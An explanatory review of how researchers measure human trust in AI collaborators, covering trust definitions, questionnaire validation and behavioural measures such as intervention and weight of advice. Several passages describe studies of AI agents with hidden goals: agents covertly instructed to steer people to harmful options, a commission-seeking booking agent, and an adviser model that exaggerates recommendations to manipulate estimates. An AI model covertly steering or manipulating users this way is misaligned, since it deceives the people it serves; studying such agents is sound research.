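# Measuring human trust in AI collaborators through behaviour and self-report

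## What trust in an AI collaborator means, and how goals can differ

Trust in an AI collaborator is a person's attitude towards a system that works with or for them, roughly how far they expect it to further their goals. Researchers mainly measure it by asking people how much they trust a system, which gives a self-report, or by watching what people do when they are free to overrule it, which gives a behavioural measure.

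Suppose a software developer asks a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code with little supervision, to repair a faulty payment page. Partway through, the developer sees the agent open an unexpected file, moves the cursor to the stop button, waits, and lets the agent carry on. An hour later the page works, and a researcher asks the developer to rate, from one to seven, how much they trusted the agent. The study *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) describes a similar process, in which developers who use such agents first decide whether to hand over a task and how much autonomy to grant, then monitor the agent and decide when to intervene.

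The researcher now has a step that the developer let stand and a rating between one and seven. Whether both measure the same thing depends on what "trust" means.

### Trust and reliance

Most of this research uses the definition of trust from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004): the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a machine or another person.

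Trust depends on both uncertainty and vulnerability. A developer who could easily check and undo every change would have little need to trust the agent. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of the field's methods, makes the general point that when there is no doubt about how the machine will perform, or no risk if it performs badly, certainty and control replace trust. This complicates laboratory work, where participants often have little to lose.

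Lee and See hold that the question of trust arises only when a person depends on an agent for something related to their own goals. Trust should therefore be judged against what the person wants, and general competence is not enough. For example, a booking agent may be very good at finding, within seconds, the flight that pays its operator the highest commission, but a traveller who wants the cheapest seat has little reason to trust it.

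Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 model of trust in organisations is the usual starting point, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. Some researchers treat trust as the risky act itself. Lee and See sort these definitions with a scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour as far as circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is an attitude, and reliance (which some papers call dependence) is behaviour that lets the agent's choice or action stand.

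Separating the attitude from the act is useful in practice because trust is only one influence on what people do. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do. Our developer may have left the stop button alone out of trust, or because it was late and reading the file would have taken twenty minutes.

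Some philosophers think people can rely on an AI system, as they rely on a chair, but cannot really trust it, because trust requires a partner capable of good will or commitment. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, set out this objection and reply that it does not settle whether people in fact treat AI systems as things they can trust. That reply seems sufficient for measurement, which concerns the person's attitude, because a person can hold that attitude towards something that does not merit it.

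### What would make an agent worth trusting

An agent's trustworthiness consists of the qualities that would justify trusting it. Everett and colleagues distinguish actual from perceived trustworthiness, because people form impressions from limited cues and either can exist without the other. A rating of an agent's honesty records the rater's impression and cannot by itself establish that the agent is honest.

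Mayer, Davis and Schoorman divided trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is the agent's skill in the relevant area. Integrity is how far it keeps to principles that the person trusting it finds acceptable. Benevolence is how closely its motives match that person's. The commission-seeking booking agent has high ability and low benevolence, and its integrity would depend on things like whether it lies about prices.

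The model was about colleagues and managers. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* finds that ability applies well to machines too, but integrity and benevolence are harder to attribute to them. Lee and See adapt the three factors to automation as performance (what the automation does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why someone built it). They define purpose, their counterpart to benevolence, as the degree to which people use the automation as its designer intended.

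The designer's intent is a good guide for an autopilot, because the designer and the pilot both want the aircraft to arrive. It is a poor guide for the booking agent, because a traveller who uses that agent exactly as its designer intended is still poorly served. Where designer and user want different things, the older idea of benevolence, a fit between the agent's aims and the person's, is the better guide.

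Everett and colleagues describe a model that divides trust in AI into performance trust and moral trust. Moral trust covers whether people see a system as ethical and sincere. The model applies as long as people judge the system in those terms, and no one has to believe that the machine has feelings. A system can be both capable and deceptive, and a question about reliability alone would miss the deception.

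### Calibration

Researchers usually care less about how much a person trusts an agent than about whether that trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches what the agent can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Overtrust can lead to misuse, in which people rely on a machine when they should not, and distrust can lead to disuse, in which they reject a machine that would have helped. In their example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

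Lee and See also distinguish resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely differences in trust follow differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large improvement in the machine barely changes the person's trust. Specificity is how far trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A developer might trust an agent to write tests but not to work on customer payments, and a single rating at the end of the day would combine the two.

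This older work tends to equate capability with trustworthiness. Lee and See's diagram of calibration, for example, plots trust against the automation's capability. This causes few problems when the machine and its operator share a goal. When their goals differ, the agent deserves less trust than its capability suggests, so a person whose trust perfectly matched the booking agent's skill would trust it too much. Calibration in such cases has to mean matching trust to trustworthiness as a whole, including benevolence.

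### Trait trust and state trust

Two developers can watch the same agent do the same work and rate it differently because one is more inclined to trust machines in general. This general inclination is trait trust, which much of the literature calls propensity to trust. It comes from personality, culture and past experience, and is fairly stable. State trust is a person's trust in one particular system at one time, and it changes with what the system does.

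Lee and See report that a person's predisposition to trust matters most when the situation is ambiguous and the person has little other information, and matters less as the relationship develops. A rating taken in the first minute of an experiment may therefore reflect the participant more than the agent. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* suggests measuring trust both before and after people have gained experience with the system, to show how the influence of predisposition fades.

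### Four ways to make goals differ

Most of the classic cases involve error. The ship's navigation system was meant to do what the crew wanted, and it failed. A goal mismatch is a difference between what the agent is optimising or favouring and what the person wants. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine the agent doing its own job perfectly. The error would disappear, but a mismatch would remain and might get worse. Researchers have built mismatches into experiments in four ways, which differ enough that a finding from one may not apply to another.

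The mildest gives human and machine the same list of aims and different priorities among them. Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, had participants search a simulated town for gunmen, one site after another. At each site a recommender robot advised the participant either to send in an armoured robot first, which is safe and slow, or to go straight in, which is fast and risky. Everyone wants to save both health and time. How much each counts depends on the reward weights, numbers that express how much the human or the robot cares about each aim:

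reward = −(health weight × health lost) − (time weight × time lost)

In an invented case, an injury and a delay each count as one unit before weighting, and the chance of a gunman is 50%. A robot with weights of 0.8 on health and 0.2 on time calculates an expected loss of 0.4 from going straight in and 0.2 from waiting, so it recommends waiting for the armoured robot. For a participant in a hurry, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the expected loss is 0.2 from going in and 0.6 from waiting, so the participant would rather go in. Neither has miscalculated, and they would still disagree even if both knew that a gunman was inside. Bhat and colleagues state that their set-up contains no true reward function, only the human's and the robot's. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) simulates the same kind of task and varies the difference between the two sets of weights.

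Bhat and colleagues' robot also has prior information about the sites that the human lacks, so the participant may be unable to tell whether a surprising recommendation comes from better knowledge or different priorities.

Another approach is to assign the agent a preference without telling the participant. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to work with an AI coding agent. The participants analysed data on a fictional farming cooperative's advisory programme and recommended a policy. On four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. In one pair, described by Turner (2026) in *AI advice and expert judgment*, the options were to measure success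 as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost.

Because a coin flip sets the agent's lean, participants would side with it about half the time if the agent had no influence, so any consistent excess over half comes from the agent. Both options are reasonable, so error in the usual sense hardly applies. Herdagdelen and colleagues contrast this with research on overreliance, which generally needs a right answer to judge whether reliance is excessive. The mismatch in goals is an odd one, since the lean is arbitrary rather than hostile and will sometimes coincide with what the analyst would have chosen anyway. The trial tests the usual assumption, as described in Anthropic's own summary, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

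The agent can also have a hidden goal that works against the participant. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical financial or emotional decisions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. The decisions were everyday ones, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend (Nonalgorithmic, *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful*, 2026). One group consulted a neutral agent that aimed to benefit them. A second consulted an agent with covert instructions to promote a harmful option, and a third consulted an agent with the same kind of hidden goal and a set of known psychological tactics. Participants rated the options before and after the conversation.

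Here a right answer exists, and the agent deliberately steers the participant away from it. The participant may be unable to tell this from incompetence, because the only difference is in the agent's instructions, which only the researchers see. Sabour and colleagues call such influence manipulation, meaning covert influence towards a hidden objective, and contrast it with persuasion, which is open and works through argument. The agent in the farming trial falls between the two, since its arguments were honest but it didn't disclose which way it leaned.

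Economic games make the conflict explicit by giving each player a separate payoff. In the trust game, which Everett and colleagues describe, one player sends some money to another, who decides how much to return. Researchers have adapted the game by making the second player an AI. An AI that returns nothing is serving its own payoff rather than making a mistake. However, Everett and colleagues note that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do. The conflict of interest may therefore exist mainly in the rules of the game, and the experiment partly measures how participants interpret it.

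### Why researchers ask as well as watch

Trust cannot be observed directly, so *Measurement of Trust in Automation* treats it as something researchers must infer. Every way of inferring it is imperfect. Behaviour has causes other than trust, as the example of the tired developer showed. People also agree with an agent by coincidence. In Bhat and colleagues' model of the search task, someone with no trust in the robot will still follow its advice whenever their own judgement agrees with it, so counting agreements would overestimate trust.

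Everett and colleagues observe that many trust questionnaires mix questions about trust itself with questions about the system's qualities, so a score can combine a person's attitude towards the system with their assessment of it. A single score also hides changes in trust, which may have risen and fallen several times in an hour. People anxious about a new technology may say they trust it but still not use it.

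Using both behavioural measures and self-report is especially useful when the agent's goals may differ from the participant's. A participant who does not know that the agent is biased or has an interest of its own cannot take this into account in a questionnaire, so their rating describes the agent as they understood it. Their choices can show that the agent influenced them, but not whether they were persuaded, went along to save effort, or suspected something and gave in. With both measures, a researcher can at least distinguish a participant who followed a misaligned agent and rated it highly from one who followed it with misgivings. The timing of the ratings also matters. Bhat and colleagues had participants move a trust slider after every site, with the robot's advice, their own choice and the outcome still on the screen, so each decision has a matching rating.

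## Questionnaires and ratings

The researcher asked the developer for a single rating of the coding agent, and many studies collect no more than that. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, researchers most often measure trust with questions they have written themselves, frequently just one about how much the person trusts the system. One question takes only seconds to answer, but the developer's rating could reflect the agent's skill, its honesty or relief that the payment page worked, and the number alone doesn't show which. Researchers who use a trust scale ask the person to rate several statements or questions (items) and average the ratings, so that the oddities of any one item matter less.

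### Building and checking a scale

Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) built the field's most widely used trust scale from words that people link with trust in machines. They grouped the words, found one cluster about trust and another about distrust, and drew 12 items from the two, according to *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025). The makers of other scales start with a theory of what trust consists of and write items for each part.

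Questionnaire items need checking. *Trust in automated vehicles*, a review, lists the main criteria as objectivity (the score does not depend on who does the scoring), reliability (the scale gives consistent results) and validity (the scale measures what its makers intended).

Researchers usually use factor analysis to find out how many different things a set of items measures. A factor is an unobserved quantity that would explain why some answers rise and fall together, and an item's loading is the strength of its link to that factor. For example, if people who call an agent dependable nearly always call it reliable too, but their answers about whether it is deceptive follow a different pattern, the items may reflect two factors. Researchers can estimate the number of factors from the data in an exploratory analysis, or specify a structure beforehand and calculate how well it fits in a confirmatory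 analysis. Two common measures of fit are the CFI, which should be at least 0.95, and the RMSEA, which should be below 0.06.

Internal consistency is the degree to which the items move together. Researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. If the answers are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is zero. The more closely the answers rise and fall together, the more the total varies and the closer alpha gets to 1. For example, if three items each have a variance of 1 and the correlation between any two is 0.5, the total has a variance of 6 and alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 3/6), or 0.75.

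People often read too much into alpha. It rises as a scale gets longer, even if the new items are no better than the old ones. A high alpha also doesn't show that the items measure one thing. McGrath and colleagues obtained an alpha of 0.94 for the Jian scale, but their factor analysis split the items into two groups. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, a review that covers knowledge tests as well as trust questionnaires, Verí (2026) points out that it makes little sense to average alphas from different kinds of instrument.

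A more direct check is whether scores change with the system's trustworthiness. Researchers show some people a trustworthy system and others an untrustworthy one, then compare the two groups' average scores. They often report the difference as Cohen's d, which divides it by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, a d of 0.8 is large.

### The main instruments

Muir's questionnaire comes from research on automated industrial plant. The short version has four items, on predictability, dependability, faith and overall trust. Researchers commonly credit this version to Muir, although *Measurement of Trust in Automation* attributes it to Lee and Moray (1992), who built on Muir's earlier work. *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust*, a study of fully automated cars, used a version with a seven-point scale. Participants rated how well they could predict the car's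 behaviour from moment to moment, how much they could count on it "to do its job", how well it would cope with other states in the future, and how much they trusted it.

In Lee and Moray's data, the predictability and dependability ratings closely followed the overall trust rating, which may be why many later researchers kept only the overall rating. A nine-item version of Muir's questionnaire adds ratings of qualities such as competence and responsibility. Bhat and colleagues' search experiments also drew on Muir.

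The Jian scale is also called the Trust in Automation Scale (TIAS) and the Trust between People and Automation scale (TPA), among other names. Its makers designed it for automated systems in general. Five of its 12 items are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". Six are positive, such as "The system is dependable", and one, "I am familiar with the system", is neither. Respondents rate each item from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). To get a single trust score, researchers subtract each negative item's rating from 8, so that a 2 for "deceptive" counts as a 6, and then average all 12. Many also replace the word "system" with "AI" or the name of a product. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, warn that any such change can affect what a scale measures, and that few researchers check whether it has.

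Madsen and Gregor (2000) wrote their scale for AI decision aids. It has 25 items, five each for understandability, technical competence, reliability, faith and personal attachment. The last two go beyond the system's performance. One faith item is about believing the system's advice when unsure that it is right, and one attachment item is about feeling a loss if the system were no longer available.

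Chancey, Handley and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, adapted this scale to Lee and See's scheme of performance, process and purpose. They asked whether trust explains how people respond to an imperfect alarm, and hypothesised that false alarms and missed dangers affect two different kinds of trust: trust in the alarm when it sounds and trust in it when it is silent.

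Malle and Ullman designed the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust for robots. Its 16 items cover performance (with words such as "reliable" and "skilled") and morality ("sincere" and "principled", for example). Respondents can mark an item as not applicable. Without this option, someone who thinks a thermostat can't be sincere would have to invent a number, and the researcher would average it with the real answers.

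### The three-item version

The Jian scale has twelve items, which is too many to ask someone every few minutes, so McGrath and colleagues set out to shorten it. Their work shows in detail what validating a scale involves.

The researchers began with two studies of the full 12-item scale, each with 270 participants in the United States. Participants read a short story about an AI system, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that recommends phone plans. In one study the system had performed well or badly, and in the other it had acted with or without integrity. The researchers compared the items on four statistics, including each item's correlation with the rest of the scale and with people's intention to use the system. The item on familiarity did worst, and three items did best: one on confidence in the assistant, one on its reliability, and the statement "I can trust the AI assistant".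 These three became the Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS).

Two further studies tested the short scale on new participants, who all read a story about the phone-plan assistant. Participants were randomly assigned to a version in which the assistant was trustworthy or one in which it was not, and to either the long or the short scale.

| What the story varied | Scale | Average, untrustworthy assistant | Average, trustworthy assistant | Cohen's d |
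|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (182 people) | 12 items | 3.45 | 5.05 | 1.6 |
| Performance (182 people) | 3 items | 2.66 | 5.22 | 2.1 |
| Integrity (180 people) | 12 items | 3.19 | 4.79 | 1.8 |
| Integrity (180 people) | 3 items | 2.92 | 5.30 | 1.9 |

The short scale, the S-TIAS, separated the two assistants at least as well as the full scale. It also predicted whether people said they would follow the assistant's recommendation. After McGrath and colleagues controlled for demographics, general readiness to trust and the version of the story, the S-TIAS explained a further 23% of the variation in intentions in the performance study and 37% in the integrity study, compared with 27% and 19% for the full scale.

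Alpha was 0.97 for the short, three-item scale in both studies, against 0.95 for the long, 12-item one. If all items vary equally, three items need an average correlation of about 0.9 to reach 0.97, whereas 12 items need only about 0.6 to reach 0.95. Respondents evidently treated confidence, reliability and trust as nearly the same thing. The short scale is fine for a quick reading of general trust, but its second and third questions add little to the first.

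The tests were also rather easy to pass. Instead of using an assistant, people read a few sentences about one that had plainly served them well or badly, then rated their trust and their intentions in the same sitting. McGrath and colleagues had chosen the three items partly for their correlation with intentions, so some success at predicting intentions was to be expected. They call for studies of actual behaviour, which can differ from both trust ratings and stated intentions. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that even a well-validated trust score does not show whether people rely on an agent when they should.

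### Before, during and after the task

Trait trust is best measured at the start, before experience with the agent can affect participants' answers. McGrath and colleagues used a six-item scale with items such as "My tendency to trust machines is high". They also asked about trust in other people, but the answers mostly had no significant correlation with trust in the AI system, so a trait question should be about machines.

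In the first performance study, even the questions about machines only weakly predicted trust in the system when it had done badly. The correlation between readiness to trust machines and trust in the system was between −0.09 and 0.15 in that case, compared with between 0.41 and 0.67 when the system had done well. General goodwill towards machines apparently mattered little once people had read about a specific failure.

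Researchers usually give the long scales at the end of a task or block of trials, because filling them in interrupts the work. Some give the same scale before and after to measure change. But *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) produced a different version for each occasion, with 14 items in two dimensions before use and 11 items in three dimensions after a task, much as Lee and See's model would predict. People who have never used a system may not yet distinguish its performance from its purpose. If so, a rise from 4 to 5 may partly reflect a change in what "trust" means to the respondent.

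To measure trust during a task, researchers need something quicker. One option is a slider after every trial, which Bhat and colleagues used in their search task. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes Desai's method, in which participants report only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same since the last report. This barely interrupts them, but each answer is relative to the one before, so researchers need many answers to reconstruct how someone's trust changed.

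Ratings taken after each trial form a trust curve when plotted against time. The area under the curve condenses it into one figure. For each pair of neighbouring ratings, the researcher multiplies the time between them by their average, and then adds up the results:

area = Σ (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) × (Tᵢ + Tᵢ₊₁)/2

T is the rating and t is the time or trial number. Dividing the area by the total time gives the average height of the curve, on the same scale as the slider. In this invented example, two people rate an agent from 0 to 100 after each of five trials:

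| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 | Area | Average height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 200 | 50 |
| Omar | 90 | 90 | 40 | 70 | 70 | 280 | 70 |

The four steps contribute 35, 45, 55 and 65 for Ines, and 90, 65, 55 and 70 for Omar. Both would rate their trust at 70 on a questionnaire after the last trial. Omar's area is larger because he trusted the agent more over the whole session, which matters if the researcher wants to explain why he checked less of the agent's work in the first two trials.

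The area also hides changes in trust between trials. Someone who gave a rating of 70 after every trial would have the same area as Omar, 280, even though Omar's trust collapsed at trial 3. That collapse may be the main result in an experiment where the agent starts to pursue its own goal halfway through. A sensible report gives the curve itself, or at least the largest drop, alongside the area.

### Whether the wording pushes ratings up

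Gutzwiller and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the Jian scale may have a positive bias, and *Measurement of Trust in Automation* cites their paper when it warns that popular measures may be flawed. Such a bias could arise, for example, because people tend to agree with whatever statement they read.

Suppose a respondent adds one point to every answer for this reason. On the full Jian scale, the scores for the seven positive items go up and those for the five reversed items go down, so the average rises by only 2/12, or about 0.17 points. On the S-TIAS, where all three items are positive, it rises by a whole point. Dropping the negative items therefore makes scores more sensitive to this bias, which alpha does not measure.

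McGrath and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, because they show that people will disagree with a positive statement when they have good reason to. Readers of the stories about a bad assistant rated it 2.66 and 2.92 on the short scale, well below the midpoint of 4 and lower than on the long scale. The assistant's faults in these stories were obvious, so it is harder to say whether people would also disagree when an agent has only a slight fault.

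How much a bias matters also depends on how researchers use the scores. If it affects two experimental groups equally, it doesn't change the difference between them. A claim that people trust an agent too much because their average rating is 5 out of 7 is harder to justify, because a rating of 5 has no fixed meaning.

### Whether distrust is a separate dimension

Jian, Bisantz and Drury treated distrust as the low end of trust. Their evidence appeared strong because ratings of the two had a correlation of about −0.95.

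Alternatively, trust and distrust may vary independently, so a person can have a lot of both or little of either. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts it on scientific references. A newcomer with no experience of chatbots has little basis for either attitude. A single score makes these two people look similar. If the first rates every item on the Jian scale 6 and the second rates every item 2, their averages after reversing the negative items are 4.3 and 3.7. Both averages suggest mild indecision, even though the first person has a good deal of evidence and the second has almost none.

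To test the two views, Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people in the United States two videos each, one of a trustworthy AI system and one of an untrustworthy one. A chatbot answered simple questions correctly or incorrectly, and a self-driving car drove safely or seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. A single factor fitted the ratings badly, with a CFI of 0.887 and an RMSEA of 0.157. Two factors, one for the trust items and one for the distrust items, fitted better, with a CFI of 0.952 and an RMSEA of 0.103. That RMSEA is still well above the usual limit, so the two-factor model is not a close fit either.

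Every distrust item is negative, and nearly every trust item is positive. People respond differently to negative statements, and this alone can produce two factors. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that this has happened in questionnaires about usability and website design. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors and could not rule out this explanation either.

Scharowski and colleagues reply that theory supports separating trust from distrust, because distrust involves emotions such as fear and suspicion that are more than an absence of confidence. They also found that positive feelings had a moderate correlation with trust but only a weak negative one with distrust. This is some evidence for the separation, but a general habit of choosing high numbers would also strengthen the first correlation and weaken the second, so the problem remains.

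*Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) used one item to measure trust and another to measure distrust, instead of a long questionnaire. In four small experiments with a total of 131 people, participants sorted images with the help of advice they believed came from an AI system. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45%, and then 90% again. Participants rated their trust and distrust five times.

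Once the advice became bad enough, trust fell and distrust rose, and neither returned to its earlier level after the advice improved. The two ratings had a strong negative correlation, as the one-dimensional view predicts. One small sign of independence was that distrust rose more among participants who had not been told to stay sceptical, while the fall in trust did not differ clearly between the groups. The researchers conclude that their results neither support nor contradict the two-dimensional view, partly because participants answering adjacent questions about trust and distrust may simply have reversed their first answer.

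Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, compared the Jian and Chancey scales using a multilevel analysis. This method separates differences between people from changes in one person's ratings, which is important when the same people rate a system repeatedly. Although both scales are meant to measure trust in automation, they measured distinct constructs. They are therefore not interchangeable, whatever the status of distrust, and a finding about "trust" from one may not hold for the other.

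The evidence favours keeping the trust and distrust scores separate, as Scharowski and colleagues recommend, and averaging the distrust items without reversing them, though it doesn't prove that distrust is a separate state of mind. Researchers can still combine the two scores later, but readers cannot recover them from a combined score. Separate scoring does lose some protection against respondents' habit of agreeing, because a trust score made up only of positive items has nothing to offset that habit.

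### Whether reliability items can register a doubt about goals

A booking agent that always finds the flight with the highest commission would score very well on Muir's questionnaire. A traveller who has worked out what the agent is doing can predict its behaviour from moment to moment and count on it to do the job its operator gave it. Only the item on overall trust gives the traveller an obvious place to object that the agent works for someone else.

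The S-TIAS seems to have the same weakness, since none of its items mentions honesty or motives. McGrath and colleagues' integrity study is the best available evidence against this concern. In the untrustworthy version of its story, the assistant put plans from paying companies at the top of the list without saying so, and the reader ended up with a plan that cost more than necessary. This goal mismatch cut the S-TIAS score from 5.30 to 2.92. People who learned that the assistant had served its sponsors also rated it less reliable and lost confidence in it.

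Two features of the story limit what can be concluded from the ratings. The mismatch came with a bad outcome, so readers may have rated the assistant lower because the phone plan was expensive rather than because of its loyalties. Readers also learned about the sponsorship from the story, whereas participants in an experiment with a hidden goal get no such explanation.

Mistakes can also raise distrust scores when there is no sign of bad intent. In Scharowski and colleagues' video of an untrustworthy chatbot, the chatbot made elementary mistakes, such as claiming that 50 is bigger than 5,000, but nothing suggested a hidden motive. Its average distrust score was still 4.81, against 2.31 for the accurate chatbot, on items that include deceptive and underhanded behaviour. A high distrust score therefore cannot by itself show that people doubt an agent's goals, because they may only doubt its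 competence.

Some questionnaires deal with motives more directly. *Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition* includes an item on whether a system exists to help users and "not out of selfish interest". Mayer and Davis (1999) wrote separate items for ability, benevolence and integrity, and the moral half of the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust has similar items. Researchers can use such items to check whether people rate a system high on skill but low on motive, as someone who has noticed a mismatch should.

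A 19-item scale by Körber has a subscale on the developers' intentions. This subscale suits the booking agent, whose operator profits from the commission, better than the farming trial, where a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. A participant in that trial could correctly rate the developers' intentions highly even though the agent was arguing for one side.

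## Behavioural measures: intervention, compliance and delegation

Behavioural measures turn records of what users do into numbers. For example, a traveller's clicks in the booking agent show whether they took the flight it suggested, looked for another or booked the trip themselves.

Most of these measures are fractions, and the denominator is usually harder to determine than the numerator. A researcher can easily establish that the developer in the payment-page example never pressed the stop button. To calculate an intervention rate, the researcher must also decide how many opportunities the developer had to press it. The researcher might count one for each file the agent opened, each command it ran, or each step the developer was watching. Two laboratories that count opportunities differently can get different rates from identical behaviour.

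| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Intervention rate | interventions / opportunities to intervene |
| Compliance rate | prompts or alarms followed / prompts or alarms given |
| Reliance rate | quiet periods in which the person left the automation alone / all quiet periods |
| Agreement rate | final choices that match the advice / all decisions with advice |
| Switch rate | first choices changed to match the advice / decisions on which first choice and advice differed |
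| Weight of advice | (final − initial) / (advice − initial) |
| Delegation rate | tasks handed over / tasks the person could have done or handed over |
| Time engaged | time with the automation on / time it was available |
| Response time | moment of response − moment of event |
| Bet | amount staked / largest stake allowed |
| Checking rate | outputs checked / outputs the person could have checked |
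| Gaze share | time spent looking at the agent's work / total time |

### Letting the agent act

To log interventions, a researcher records each opportunity to intervene, whether the person stopped, overrode or took over from the agent, and when they did so. The method works for drivers in a self-parking car and for people watching a robot clear a table. Opportunities are easier to count when a coding agent asks permission before each step, because each request is an opportunity to intervene.

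An intervention can last for a single action or for the rest of the session, so researchers need to record the duration of interventions as well as their number. Suppose two operators each supervise a machine for an hour. One takes over once, for 40 minutes, and the other takes over eight times, for five minutes each. Both use the automation for 20 minutes, but the second operator intervenes eight times as often. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* cites Lee and Moray's proposal that operators are biased towards manual control but reluctant to switch between manual and automatic. If so, the long takeover may partly reflect reluctance to switch back.

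Research on alarms distinguishes compliance, which is acting on a warning when it sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on without checking while the system is silent. An operator can show one without the other. After many false alarms, for example, they may ignore warnings but still assume that all is well when the system is silent.

In delegation, a person hands over a task they could have done themselves, before there is any result to look at. The log must therefore include the tasks they kept as well as the ones they handed over. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* treats delegation as a stronger sign of trust than reliance, because reliance may consist of doing nothing. That reasoning holds only if delegating takes a deliberate act, which it does not when the agent does the task unless someone objects.

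### Taking the agent's advice

With an adviser, the simplest record is how often the person's final choice matches the recommendation. This agreement rate can be high when the advice has had no influence at all. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) points out that if a person and an adviser decide independently, their rate of agreement depends on the accuracy of both. For a choice between two options:

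agreement = (person's accuracy × adviser's accuracy) + (person's error rate × adviser's error rate)

Someone who is right 80% of the time will agree with an adviser who is right 90% of the time on 74% of decisions without looking at the advice, because both will be right on 72% and both wrong on 2%. For someone who is right 60% of the time, agreement falls to 58%. A researcher who measured trust by agreement would conclude that the more accurate person trusted the adviser more.

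The usual remedy is to ask people for a decision, show them the agent's advice and then ask again. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system. Researchers can then calculate the switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the agent's answer. Some researchers reserve "compliance" for these switches.

*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) showed participants the advice only when it contradicted their first choice. Showing advice that confirmed their choice seemed a waste of time, because nobody in a trial run with ten students had changed an answer after such advice. But participants learned that advice appeared only when the model disagreed, so seeing it meant something it wouldn't in ordinary use, and they never saw the model agree with them.

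For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the recommendation:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Someone who first estimates 40, hears advice of 60 and settles on 50 gives the advice a weight of (50 − 40)/(60 − 40), or 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that the distance between the final estimate and the advice can't measure how much the advice influenced someone, since their final estimate may be close to a model's prediction only because their first one was.

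The fraction can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the advice is 60, a person who moves away from it, from 40 to 35, scores −0.25, and one who overshoots from 40 to 70 scores 1.5. When the first estimate is already close to the advice, small adjustments can produce large weights. Going from 59 to 62 on advice of 60, for example, gives a weight of 3. If the first estimate equals the advice, the weight is undefined. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which cases to drop or cap. The appendix in Raees and Papangelis prints the formula upside down, which puts zero in the denominator for a person who ignores the advice.

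A moderate weight looks like healthy caution, but with a strategic adviser it may be nothing of the sort. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an adviser that wants to steer a person's final estimate to a target, which need not be the truth. If the adviser knows the person's starting point and how heavily they weigh advice, it can exaggerate to compensate:

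recommendation = initial + (target − initial) / weight of advice

An adviser who wants to move someone from 40 to 60 can recommend 80 if that person always moves halfway towards the advice. The person discounts the advice by half and scores 0.5, but still ends up at 60, as the adviser wanted. Researchers studying a goal mismatch should therefore report where people ended up as well as how far they moved relative to the advice.

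### Bets, response times and checks

Researchers can measure trust by asking people to bet on whether an AI system is right. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 questions, each with a simulated AI system's answer and stated confidence. The questions had fictional premises, so participants could not know the answers or look them up. For each question, participants judged whether the system was right, bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the outcome.

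In one group, the system gave five wrong answers in a row with high confidence, starting with the eleventh answer. This group bet 5 cents on average and judged correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a control group that saw no such run. Its bets stayed lower long after the system's confidence had become accurate again.

Dhuliawala and colleagues use the bet as a proxy for trust, but strictly speaking, participants staked money on their own reading of the system. A person who was sure that an answer was wrong could bet 10 cents against it. The run of confident errors damaged people's faith in their ability to use the confidence figure, which is related to trust but not the same.

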